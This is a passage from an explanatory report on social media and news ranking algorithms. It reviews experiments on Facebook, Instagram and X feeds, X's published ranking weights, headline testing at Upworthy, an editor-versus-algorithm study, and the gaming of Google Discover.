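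People switched to the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the default ranking. The default group spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from 2018 in which a Facebook employee had already written that use "immediately drops" when the company turns ranking off.

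The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

| | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so a 68.8% increase means that untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% of a Facebook feed to about 4.4%. Facebook's chronological feed also showed more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It was more civil and less one-sided than the default feed, but its sources were less trustworthy.

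The default feed in this comparison combined predictions of engagement with demotions for posts that Facebook's software classified as harmful. Switching to chronological order removed both, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Facebook had also softened the 2018 formula. In spring 2020 it stopped giving civic and health posts extra credit for chains of reshares, and at about the time the experiment began it set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The results therefore do not show how the original weights compared with chronological order.

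The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization over issues, affective polarization or other key attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere. Tech Policy Press notes that the result may also have arisen because people in the chronological group still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. A later experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect on opinions. Its results raise the possibility that turning an algorithm off does not undo the effects it has already had.

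The null result also doesn't contradict the parties' complaints. If a Polish party posts more attacks because attacks rank well, everyone who follows it sees more attacks, whether their own feed is ranked or chronological. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the study by Guess and colleagues, whose design could not capture changes in what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking can therefore seriously harm the information available to everyone even if its effects on individual beliefs are weak. The argument supports the possibility of such harm, but measuring it would require comparing whole populations, such as countries where Facebook used different weights.

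### Reshares and like-minded sources

Two related experiments changed the default feed without replacing it. The first, also led by Guess, Malhotra and Pan, removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants also knew less about the news afterward, because reshares carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports the second experiment, led by Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw more content from the other political side and less uncivil language. Neither experiment detectably changed polarization, and the second found no effect on any of eight planned measures, including belief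 in false claims.

In the like-minded study, the median US user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from the other side, with the rest from sources that were neither. Most of this content was not political. A fourth paper from the project, by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, looked only at links to political news and found that many had a mainly conservative or mainly liberal audience. Of the widely shared political links that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals. Facebook thus supplied a much less balanced mix of political news than Google's results pages did in the study by Robertson and colleagues, though the two studies used different measures.

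### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook changed its default ranking during the experiments. False claims of voter fraud spread quickly after the election on November 3, 2020, and the company made temporary changes to reduce them, including giving more weight to an internal score for the quality of a publisher's journalism. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such "break-glass" changes and point out that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Readers of that study might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation, when part of the reduction came from the temporary changes.

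To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset on views of news links on Facebook. Between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, the share of those views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in the chronological one. The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase from the default feed to the chronological one.

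If the whole 24% drop came from the emergency measures and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The correction needed is probably smaller, because only seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks came after the election. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims after the vote may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that Guess and colleagues were right about the direction of the difference but may have overstated its size for normal times.

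*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent study of 1.3 million Americans' desktop browsing. The study found that the emergency change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their month-to-month traffic, which is a reason to doubt that the measures changed much outside Facebook.

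Guess and colleagues published a reply in *Science* alongside the criticism. Their original paper had acknowledged that the results might differ under another ranking system, and the researchers said that Meta had no control over their conclusions. Meta told the journal's editor, Holden Thorp, that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction, but he raised the matter anyway because "there's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper," as quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

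The null results on attitudes survive this criticism, but they apply only to a comparison between chronological order and a feed that Facebook was actively trying to clean up. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company under study could change its ranking to look better, and outsiders would have no record of the change. They do not show that Facebook did this. Their finding is also encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that a platform can reduce exposure to untrustworthy news within weeks.

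### Less politics, then more

In 2021 Facebook began to show less political content. It stopped recommending political groups, and in August it expanded tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects like politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. YouTube, which had reached a similar view about news and health, added scores for authority, while Facebook mostly reduced the amount of political material.

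Talaga and colleagues estimated how this affected news, using 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from 2016 to early 2025 and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a much larger change than after 2018. The organisations did not post less, and reactions to 21 pages run by shops, restaurants, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose by 78% over the same period. Facebook had not lost users, and people had not turned away from news elsewhere.

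Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, and a page run by Walmart or Netflix is an imperfect comparison for a newspaper's. Still, such a large fall, in news alone, is strong evidence that the ranking caused it. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but high-quality ones also lost heavily. A user in 2024 therefore probably saw less false news than in 2021 but also learned less about public affairs from Facebook. Studies that track only the share of untrustworthy news would show an improvement and miss this drop in learning.

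Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its new head of global affairs, announced that Facebook would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts and would recommend more political content. Meta also ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that the company was removing many of the demotions it had applied to posts its software predicted might break the rules.

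Reactions to news then increased, especially for low-quality outlets. Talaga and colleagues' data end on February 13, 2025, only weeks after the announcement, and the recovery had begun around the November 2024 election, so some of it may reflect interest in the election and the new government. Low-quality outlets stood to benefit from a return to engagement ranking because they had averaged 2,924 reactions per post over the whole period, compared with 915 for high-quality ones.

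## X: what the "For you" feed adds and removes

Facebook's point values became public through leaked documents, but X, which was called Twitter until 2023, has published much of its ranking code. X also lets users choose between two feeds. In 2023, the year of two of the main studies, the "Following" tab was chronological. The default "For you" tab added posts from accounts the user didn't follow and ordered everything by predicted engagement. Researchers could therefore compare both feeds for the same person without X's cooperation.

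### The published weights

Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The score was a weighted sum of predicted actions. Compared with a repost, a like counted half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author then answered 75 times as much, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter later replaced these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5. PostEverywhere, a social media software company, lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for reporting a post.

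In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. According to its documentation, *x algorithm*, engineers had removed every hand-written feature, and a neural network called Phoenix made the predictions. Phoenix is based on Musk's language model Grok and learns from each user's history. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency but did not allow a real audit.

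X added the weights on August 13, 2026. It said it wanted people to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, and a reply, a quotation or a private message with the post 5 each. Copying the link to share it elsewhere counts 20. Blocking the author counts −31.2, pressing "Not interested" −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

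The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have taken it. Viewers are on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. Some readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's staff added a note the next day to correct this.

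### Scoring two posts

The table uses the August 2026 weights and made-up probabilities for two invented posts and one invented viewer. In the first post, a newspaper the viewer follows explains what is in a budget bill. In the second, a politician the viewer dislikes and does not follow insults people who vote as the viewer does.

| Action | Weight | Budget post: chance | Budget post: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
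|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.06% | −0.026 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0005% | −0.001 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.025 | | 0.067 |

The viewer is eight times as likely to like the budget post, but the insult scores more than twice as high. Nearly all of the insult's points come from the 2% chance of a reply. The published list gives all replies the same weight, whether they thank the author or abuse them. X then multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to 0.050, still twice that of the budget post. Under the revised 2023 weights, the insult would have scored six times as high as the budget post before this discount.

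The negative weights let viewers lower a post's score. The insult's original score would drop below the budget post's if the chance of a "Not interested" press rose from 0.06% to about 0.16%, or one press for every thirteen replies. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's commentary on the 2023 code, calls the heavy weight on negative feedback good news because users can teach the system what they don't want. It also welcomes the apparent absence of any prediction of how long people would pause on a post, because people stare at trashy posts they would never share. Viewing time now counts, however, and each predicted second adds 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code. Multiplied out, ten seconds would add as much as an 8% chance of a like, though the walk-through cautions that other steps in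 the model may change the real contribution.

X had also adjusted the reply weight a month earlier. Hutchinson (2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*) reported in July that X had begun to favour posts from people who follow each other. In the code, an original post from a mutual gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If a friend's holiday photo has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.6% chance of a reply, its score rises from 0.040 to 0.130. This moves the photo from below the discounted insult to well above it, while the budget post stays last.

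### Changes after the score

Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so it makes the independence assumption that Robertson described in 1977. Later steps adjust the list. Each further post by the same author gets a lower score multiplier, down to 0.25. One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position. A final step separates posts that are too similar. Like re-ranking elsewhere, these rules vary authors and topics but do not check whether each side of a dispute appears.

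X also removes some posts from "For you" by rule. Its software labels posts and accounts for spam, malicious links, abuse, violence and other problems. The rules are stricter for showing a post to people who don't follow its author, so a post labelled as possible spam can remain visible to followers while X stops recommending it to anyone else. Antipov notes that this fits a common complaint that an author's regular audience still responds but new readers suddenly stop arriving. X is testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts.

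The August numbers may already be out of date. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on October 20, 2026 that Musk had announced two more changes, intended to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

### More anger, and more from the other side

Judging by the formula, posts that provoke people should do well. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023, shortly before Twitter first released code. They recruited 806 American users and let each take part up to four times, for 1,730 sessions in all. In each session, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown the person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about every tweet in random order. Because each user rated both sets, differences between users could not explain the results.

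Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, as well as more sadness and anxiety. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. The readers made these judgements, but labels from the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

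Readers also reported feeling worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. These were immediate reactions to individual tweets, so they do not show a lasting change in affective polarization. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram looked for such a change and did not find one.

However, the ranked feed showed readers a larger share of political tweets from the other side, so it was not a filter bubble. That share was 11% in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked feed, while the share from the reader's own side was 48% and 50%. Ranking by engagement therefore improved the feed a little by the simplest measure of balance. But a reader who sees opponents mainly through angrier and more hostile posts may not learn much about the reasons for their views.

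Users also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They preferred the ranked tweets overall, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain for a system with a large effect on how long people stay. They liked the political tweets that ranking selected 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed.

### Why people engage with what they don't want

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain this kind of gap in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side may make the user continue to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to continue by comparing the value of doing so with other uses of the time.

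Suppose the first post someone reads is worth five minutes of their time, the rest are worth nothing, and each takes a minute to read. After each post, they will stop if they reflect, but impulse may keep them reading. If impulse wins half the time, they read two posts on average and come out three minutes ahead. If it wins 79% of the time, they read almost five posts and gain almost nothing. At 90%, they read ten and lose five minutes. A person who can foresee that loss will stop opening the app, but until then measured engagement keeps rising.

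The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do, so it treats longer sessions as evidence that the posts have improved. Better intentions would not correct this mistake, because the platform would still not know why people stayed. Ranking by engagement can still serve users well if the posts that tempt them are also the ones they value, which depends on the posts available.

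Similarly, the insult in the example gets an angry reply from someone who would rather not have seen it, and the ranking software counts that reply as a success. For sports or jokes, what people do and what they want may be fairly close, which would explain why Milli and colleagues found the largest disagreement in politics. Survey answers can also be inaccurate, since someone may say they want calm discussion because it is the respectable answer.

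### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed ranked by those answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisan material and hostility than the feed ranked by engagement, and readers felt happier.

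The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks by the reader's own side on its opponents did not decline. People had mostly asked not to hear from their opponents, and granting that request made their political information less balanced.

A small change avoided much of this. Many tweets had equal scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the ranking met users' stated preferences equally well, with much less divisive material and no stronger echo chamber. This was only a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform has far more tweets to choose from, and people might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more. The participants were also younger and more Democratic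 than American Twitter users in general.

### Replies and personal values

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked directly at replies and compared what users say they value with what the two feeds contain. The first author is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded their "For you" and "Following" feeds. The researchers chose the participants to match national proportions by ethnicity, gender and party.

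Each user filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, humility, dominance and hedonism. The researchers measured the same values in the posts and compared the results with the user's answers. For someone who rates tolerance high and dominance low, a post praising patience with one's neighbours would fit their values, and one boasting about crushing an opponent would conflict with them.

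Posts from the accounts people followed generally reflected their values. Overall, the values in the posts that "For you" was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with the user's own. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but often replied to posts that conflicted with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of all interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the ranking appeared to learn more from them than from more common actions, which would happen if it gave replies a large weight.

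The mismatch was greater for Democrats. They often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the ranking then showed them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, but Epstein told 404 Media that the reason for the party difference is unclear. Right-wing posts may be more common on X, so Democrats see more posts to argue with, or Democrats may be more inclined to answer posts they dislike.

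The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. A post that angers one user may attract many likes from others and rank highly because of them. But the company's own account supports the reply explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies and called the reply prediction the "largest contributor" to provocative posts in people's feeds. Bier said that the July boost for friends' posts had reduced such material by an order of magnitude. 404 Media quotes Bier as calling the boost "15x", but the published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which quadruples it. Bier gave no data for the reduction, and outsiders have not confirmed it.

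Ranking by values would also have risks. Epstein calls a feed where everything agrees with the user's values "a very scary and dark reality". In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, senior author Michael Bernstein argues that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. The simulated feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences gives good reason to worry about the latter.

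### Fewer news posts, more activists

The largest independent experiment on X's feed measured both what users saw and what they believed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, randomly assigned them to "For you" or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. A smaller group ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, collecting 268,532 posts from each. A language model, checked against human judgements, labelled the posts.

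| Share of posts | Chronological feed | "For you" feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| of which liberal | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| of which conservative | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| of which liberal | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| of which conservative | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political content from any account | 46.5% | 50.2% |

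Posts from news organisations were 58% less frequent in "For you" than in the chronological feed, while posts from activists were 27% more frequent and those from entertainment accounts 21.5% more frequent. "For you" contained slightly more politics, but much less of it came from news organisations. For every ten posts by news organisations, the chronological feed had eight by activists, and "For you" had twenty-four.

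This is the clearest sign in the X studies that ranking can make a feed less comprehensive. A feed with less than half as much news probably covers fewer of the day's events, particularly the ones that nobody is campaigning about. News organisations are not complete or neutral, though, and activists can report facts that newspapers miss. Gauthier and colleagues did not count the events or views that appeared, so the size of the loss in coverage is unknown.

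Liberal, conservative and unlabeled news outlets lost similar proportions of their share, about 56%, 59% and 58% respectively. The conservative tilt came from other accounts. Conservative posts were about 20% more frequent in "For you", and liberal posts only 3%. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political material. Among Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats thus still saw very little from the other side, but a little more than before, which fits the party difference that Epstein and colleagues later found. For both groups, the ranking promoted activists from their own side more strongly than activists from the other.

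### What happened to people's opinions

Gauthier and colleagues ran two experiments at once because some users had already chosen the chronological feed. About 1,200 of the users who finished the study had started on that feed, and roughly half of them switched to "For you". Those who switched became more conservative in their political views than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

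People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. Those attitudes may be too settled to change in seven weeks, whereas views on a current investigation or a war are easier to shift.

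The other 3,759 participants had started on "For you", and about half of them switched to the chronological feed. Switching did not detectably change their views. The difference on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. Too small a sample is unlikely to explain this, since the group was three times as large as the one that showed an effect.

### Why switching off did not undo it

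Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts people follow. "For you" shows users posts by strangers, and some users then follow those strangers. In the group that switched to "For you", 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers had identified, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase in following political activists. People who turned the ranking off kept following the accounts they had found through it, and a chronological feed shows everything those accounts post.

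A few newly followed accounts can fill much of a chronological feed. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and then follows five activists who each post twenty times a day, half of the posts will come from those five when the user returns to the chronological feed. The researchers estimated the actual effect by working out what users' chronological feeds would contain after the seven weeks. Users who had spent that time on "For you" would see 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, a rise of 60%, and 6 points more from conservative activists.

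This could also explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes, since they only switched ranking off for people who had used it for years. A chronological feed still reflects the ranking if the ranking helped someone find the accounts in it. Experiments in which people left Facebook, and so also lost the accounts they followed, did find political effects. Leaving reduced polarization in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

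The account-following explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got the same results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The evidence on accounts also comes from a smaller group, since only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. The 3.7-point increase in the share of people following a conservative account may be too small to explain the whole average shift. Reading the promoted posts for seven weeks probably had some effect of its own.

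Switching off "For you" also changed the feed more than the account-following explanation suggests. In the small group that recorded its feeds at the end, people who had switched it off saw considerably more posts from liberal and conservative news outlets, and fewer from liberal activists. Their opinions stayed the same, so seven weeks of seeing more news was not enough to move them back.

The experiment has other limits. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test the groups reliably. The participants were active users, who see more of the feed than others do. Most participants' use of the assigned feed was self-reported, and 85% said they had always or mostly kept to it. The experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, on a version of the ranking that X has since replaced.

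### Engagement ranking or X's other choices

Comparing the two tabs measures the combined effect of all their differences. "For you" changes the order of posts, adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and applies rules about spam, abuse and other labelled material. The result also depends on the politics of X's users. If conservatives post and react more than others, a formula with no political term will still promote more conservative posts.

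Engagement ranking is a good explanation for the extra anger and entertainment. Posts in "For you" had nearly five times as many likes and five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed, and the rise in entertainment has no obvious political motive. The loss of news also fits the formula. Under the August 2026 weights, opening an outside link counts only 0.2, so a 10% chance that the viewer will open a newspaper's article adds no more to the post's score than a 0.4% chance of a reply. A reader who opens the article, reads it and leaves satisfied therefore adds almost nothing to that score. The positive weights for 2023, as listed by PostEverywhere, include no term for opening an outside link.

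But X could have chosen other weights and still ranked posts by predicted engagement. Staff could count a visit to an article as highly as a reply, or give less weight to replies written to people the user dislikes. Managers decided to lower the weight of a reply from 27 to 13.5 and then to 5, which in the invented example greatly reduced the insult's advantage without removing it. Newspapers and angry politicians do better or worse depending on which actions X rewards. Social Media Today, a trade publication, tells brands that divisive posts meant to provoke responses still work, but have become risky because of the penalties for reports and blocks.

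The conservative tilt is harder to explain. Musk has been accused of raising the reach of his own posts and those of his allies, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that a partial release of code can settle the accusations. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues counts against Musk being the only cause. It found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Musk owned the company and when many conservatives believed Twitter was holding their posts back. This makes engagement a credible cause of part of the tilt, but it can't show how much Musk added.

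Outsiders can't separate these causes using the published code either. The August release includes the software that trains Phoenix, but the data supplied for experiments are synthetic. Phoenix itself learns from the recorded behaviour of X's users, so an outsider who reads the weights still can't tell which posts the model predicts a given person will reply to. A better test would keep the same pool of posts and change only their order, as researchers have begun to do on X with browser extensions. X could also set the reply weight to zero for a random group of users and publish how the news, anger and political tilt in their feeds changed.

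## News publishers: headlines, front pages and recommendations chosen by clicks

Opening a newspaper's article adds very little to a post's score on X. Publishers choose the ranking objective on their own sites, and many watch clicks closely. Clicks can influence how editors word a headline, which stories they put near the top of the front page, and which subjects they cover. The effect on coverage reaches furthest, because a feed or search engine can only rank what somebody has written.

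### Testing headlines on readers

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012, called itself a positive news outlet and at its peak reached more people than *The New York Times*. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising, and the site showed these to visitors at random to see which had the highest click-through rate.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Claire Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used Upworthy's records from January 2013 to April 2015 to test whether negative words attract clicks. They analysed 12,448 tests, each comparing several headlines for the same story, with 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks overall. They registered their hypotheses before they received these data, so they could not fit the hypotheses to the results. They used a standard dictionary to classify words as negative, such as "wrong"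 and "awful", or positive, such as "love" and "beautiful".

In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. Other choices of wording can matter much more. In one test, four headlines for a story about marijuana had rates between 0.58% and 0.94%.

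The researchers expected words expressing anger and fear to attract clicks, but anger had no clear effect, fear reduced clicks, and sadness increased them. The researchers suggest that people open articles in private but share them in public, where they have other motives, such as showing which group they belong to. A site that ranks by clicks may therefore promote different emotions from one that ranks by replies or shares. This could explain why anger does well in X's ranked feed but had no clear effect on clicks for Upworthy's headlines.

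Stories about government and the economy drew fewer clicks than stories about entertainment or individual people, but they gained the most clicks from negative words in their headlines. An editor who chose by clicks would run fewer stories about public affairs and give them more negative headlines.

Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a negative headline may also have been more specific or more surprising than the others, and adjusting for length and complexity does not rule this out. Upworthy was also known for clickbait, and its click rates fell over the years, perhaps because readers got used to the style. Counting words also can't show whether a headline was accurate, and a negative headline may be the fair one if a policy has failed.

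### An editor against an algorithm

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) compared an editor's choice of stories with a personalised recommender's, in an experiment on a German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The site has more than 20 million visitors a month and depends on advertising. The details and the figures that follow come from an earlier working paper (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), and some may differ in the published version.

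The front page listed about 80 articles, one below the other. On half of the visits, chosen at random, readers saw them in the editor's order. On the other visits, the top three articles stayed the same, but an algorithm filled the fourth slot with an article from the category the reader was most likely to click. The algorithm combined the reader's past clicks with what other readers were currently clicking. It typically moved an article up ten places.

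| Comparison | Clicks on the fourth slot, algorithm against editor |
|---|---|
| All visits | −1.1% |
| Visits by the same reader | about +4% |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days without fresh personal data | −11% |

The first two rows differ mainly because the algorithm did badly with readers it had little data on, and comparing visits by the same reader leaves out everyone who came only once. The editor did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about five. Beyond 50 visits, more data made little difference. The last row comes from a programming mistake in January 2018 that cut the algorithm off from new data about each reader.

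The editor also did better on days with surprising news, such as sudden developments in the talks to form a German government or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Past clicks are a poor guide to events that have just happened. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023), the university's summary of the published study, reports that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones, and that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

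However, the editors followed the site's traffic figures closely, and the categories that got the most clicks also got the most space on the front page. The experiment therefore compared two ways of pursuing a similar goal, and it can't show how an editor who cared only about informing people would have done.

Claussen and colleagues also measured the range of stories people read, with an index economists use for market concentration. They squared each broad category's share of a reader's clicks, such as the share for politics, sport or finance, then added the squares and multiplied the total by 10,000. Someone who reads only sport scores 10,000, and someone who splits their clicks evenly between four categories scores 2,500.

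The algorithm raised this index by 6% for clicks on the fourth slot. The average was about 7,500, roughly the score of a reader who gives 85% of their clicks to one category and 15% to another. A 6% rise would change that split to about 88% and 12%. The narrowing grew as people returned, and was greater for those who already read narrowly before the experiment. The change is small and limited to a single slot, but there is good evidence that personalisation caused it, because each visit got a randomly chosen version of the page.

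The index measures subjects but not opinions, so a reader who moved from sport to politics could score the same while seeing only one side of every political dispute.

### Google Discover

Many readers never see a publisher's front page because another company's feed picks articles for them. *Explaining Google Discover* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of the largest such feeds. Discover picks articles, videos and posts for each user without requiring a search. It appears in the Google app, on Google's mobile homepage and in new Chrome tabs.

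Search brought 565 American and British publishers 19% of their traffic in July 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. That figure includes Discover, which had become the larger source of visits from Google. Chartbeat, an analytics company, found that Discover accounted for more than two-thirds of Google traffic to the biggest news sites. These figures come from different groups of sites, but they suggest that Discover supplies about an eighth of publishers' traffic.

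PPC Land reported that Discover's share of Google's mobile traffic to publishers rose from 37% in 2023 to 67.5% in 2025. Publishers came to rely more on Discover mainly because traffic from search shrank faster than traffic from Discover. Chartbeat's figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that visits from Discover fell by 15% between December 2024 and December 2025, while visits from ordinary search fell by 34%.

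In November 2025, the top story in Discover's British rankings was a false report, from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject", that people over 60 would get free television licences. Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, reports that it was visible to 2.95 million people and that a detection tool classified it as entirely AI-generated. Another false story, about changes to bus passes, reached 1.85 million.

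Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who tracks such sites, told Waugh how their owners get them into Discover. The owners buy the lapsed web addresses of sites that Google used to index, look for subjects that are popular on social networks, and generate several articles about each. Then they supply what they call the "spark", a burst of clicks from Facebook groups or from services that sell fake traffic. Discover treats clicks as a sign of interest, so these clicks can bring in real readers.

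Waugh (2025) reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that Manach had counted more than 4,000 of these sites by July 2025. By November the count had passed 8,000 in French alone. The increase may be partly due to a longer search, but cheap text generators make it easier to try many articles and see which ones Discover shows.

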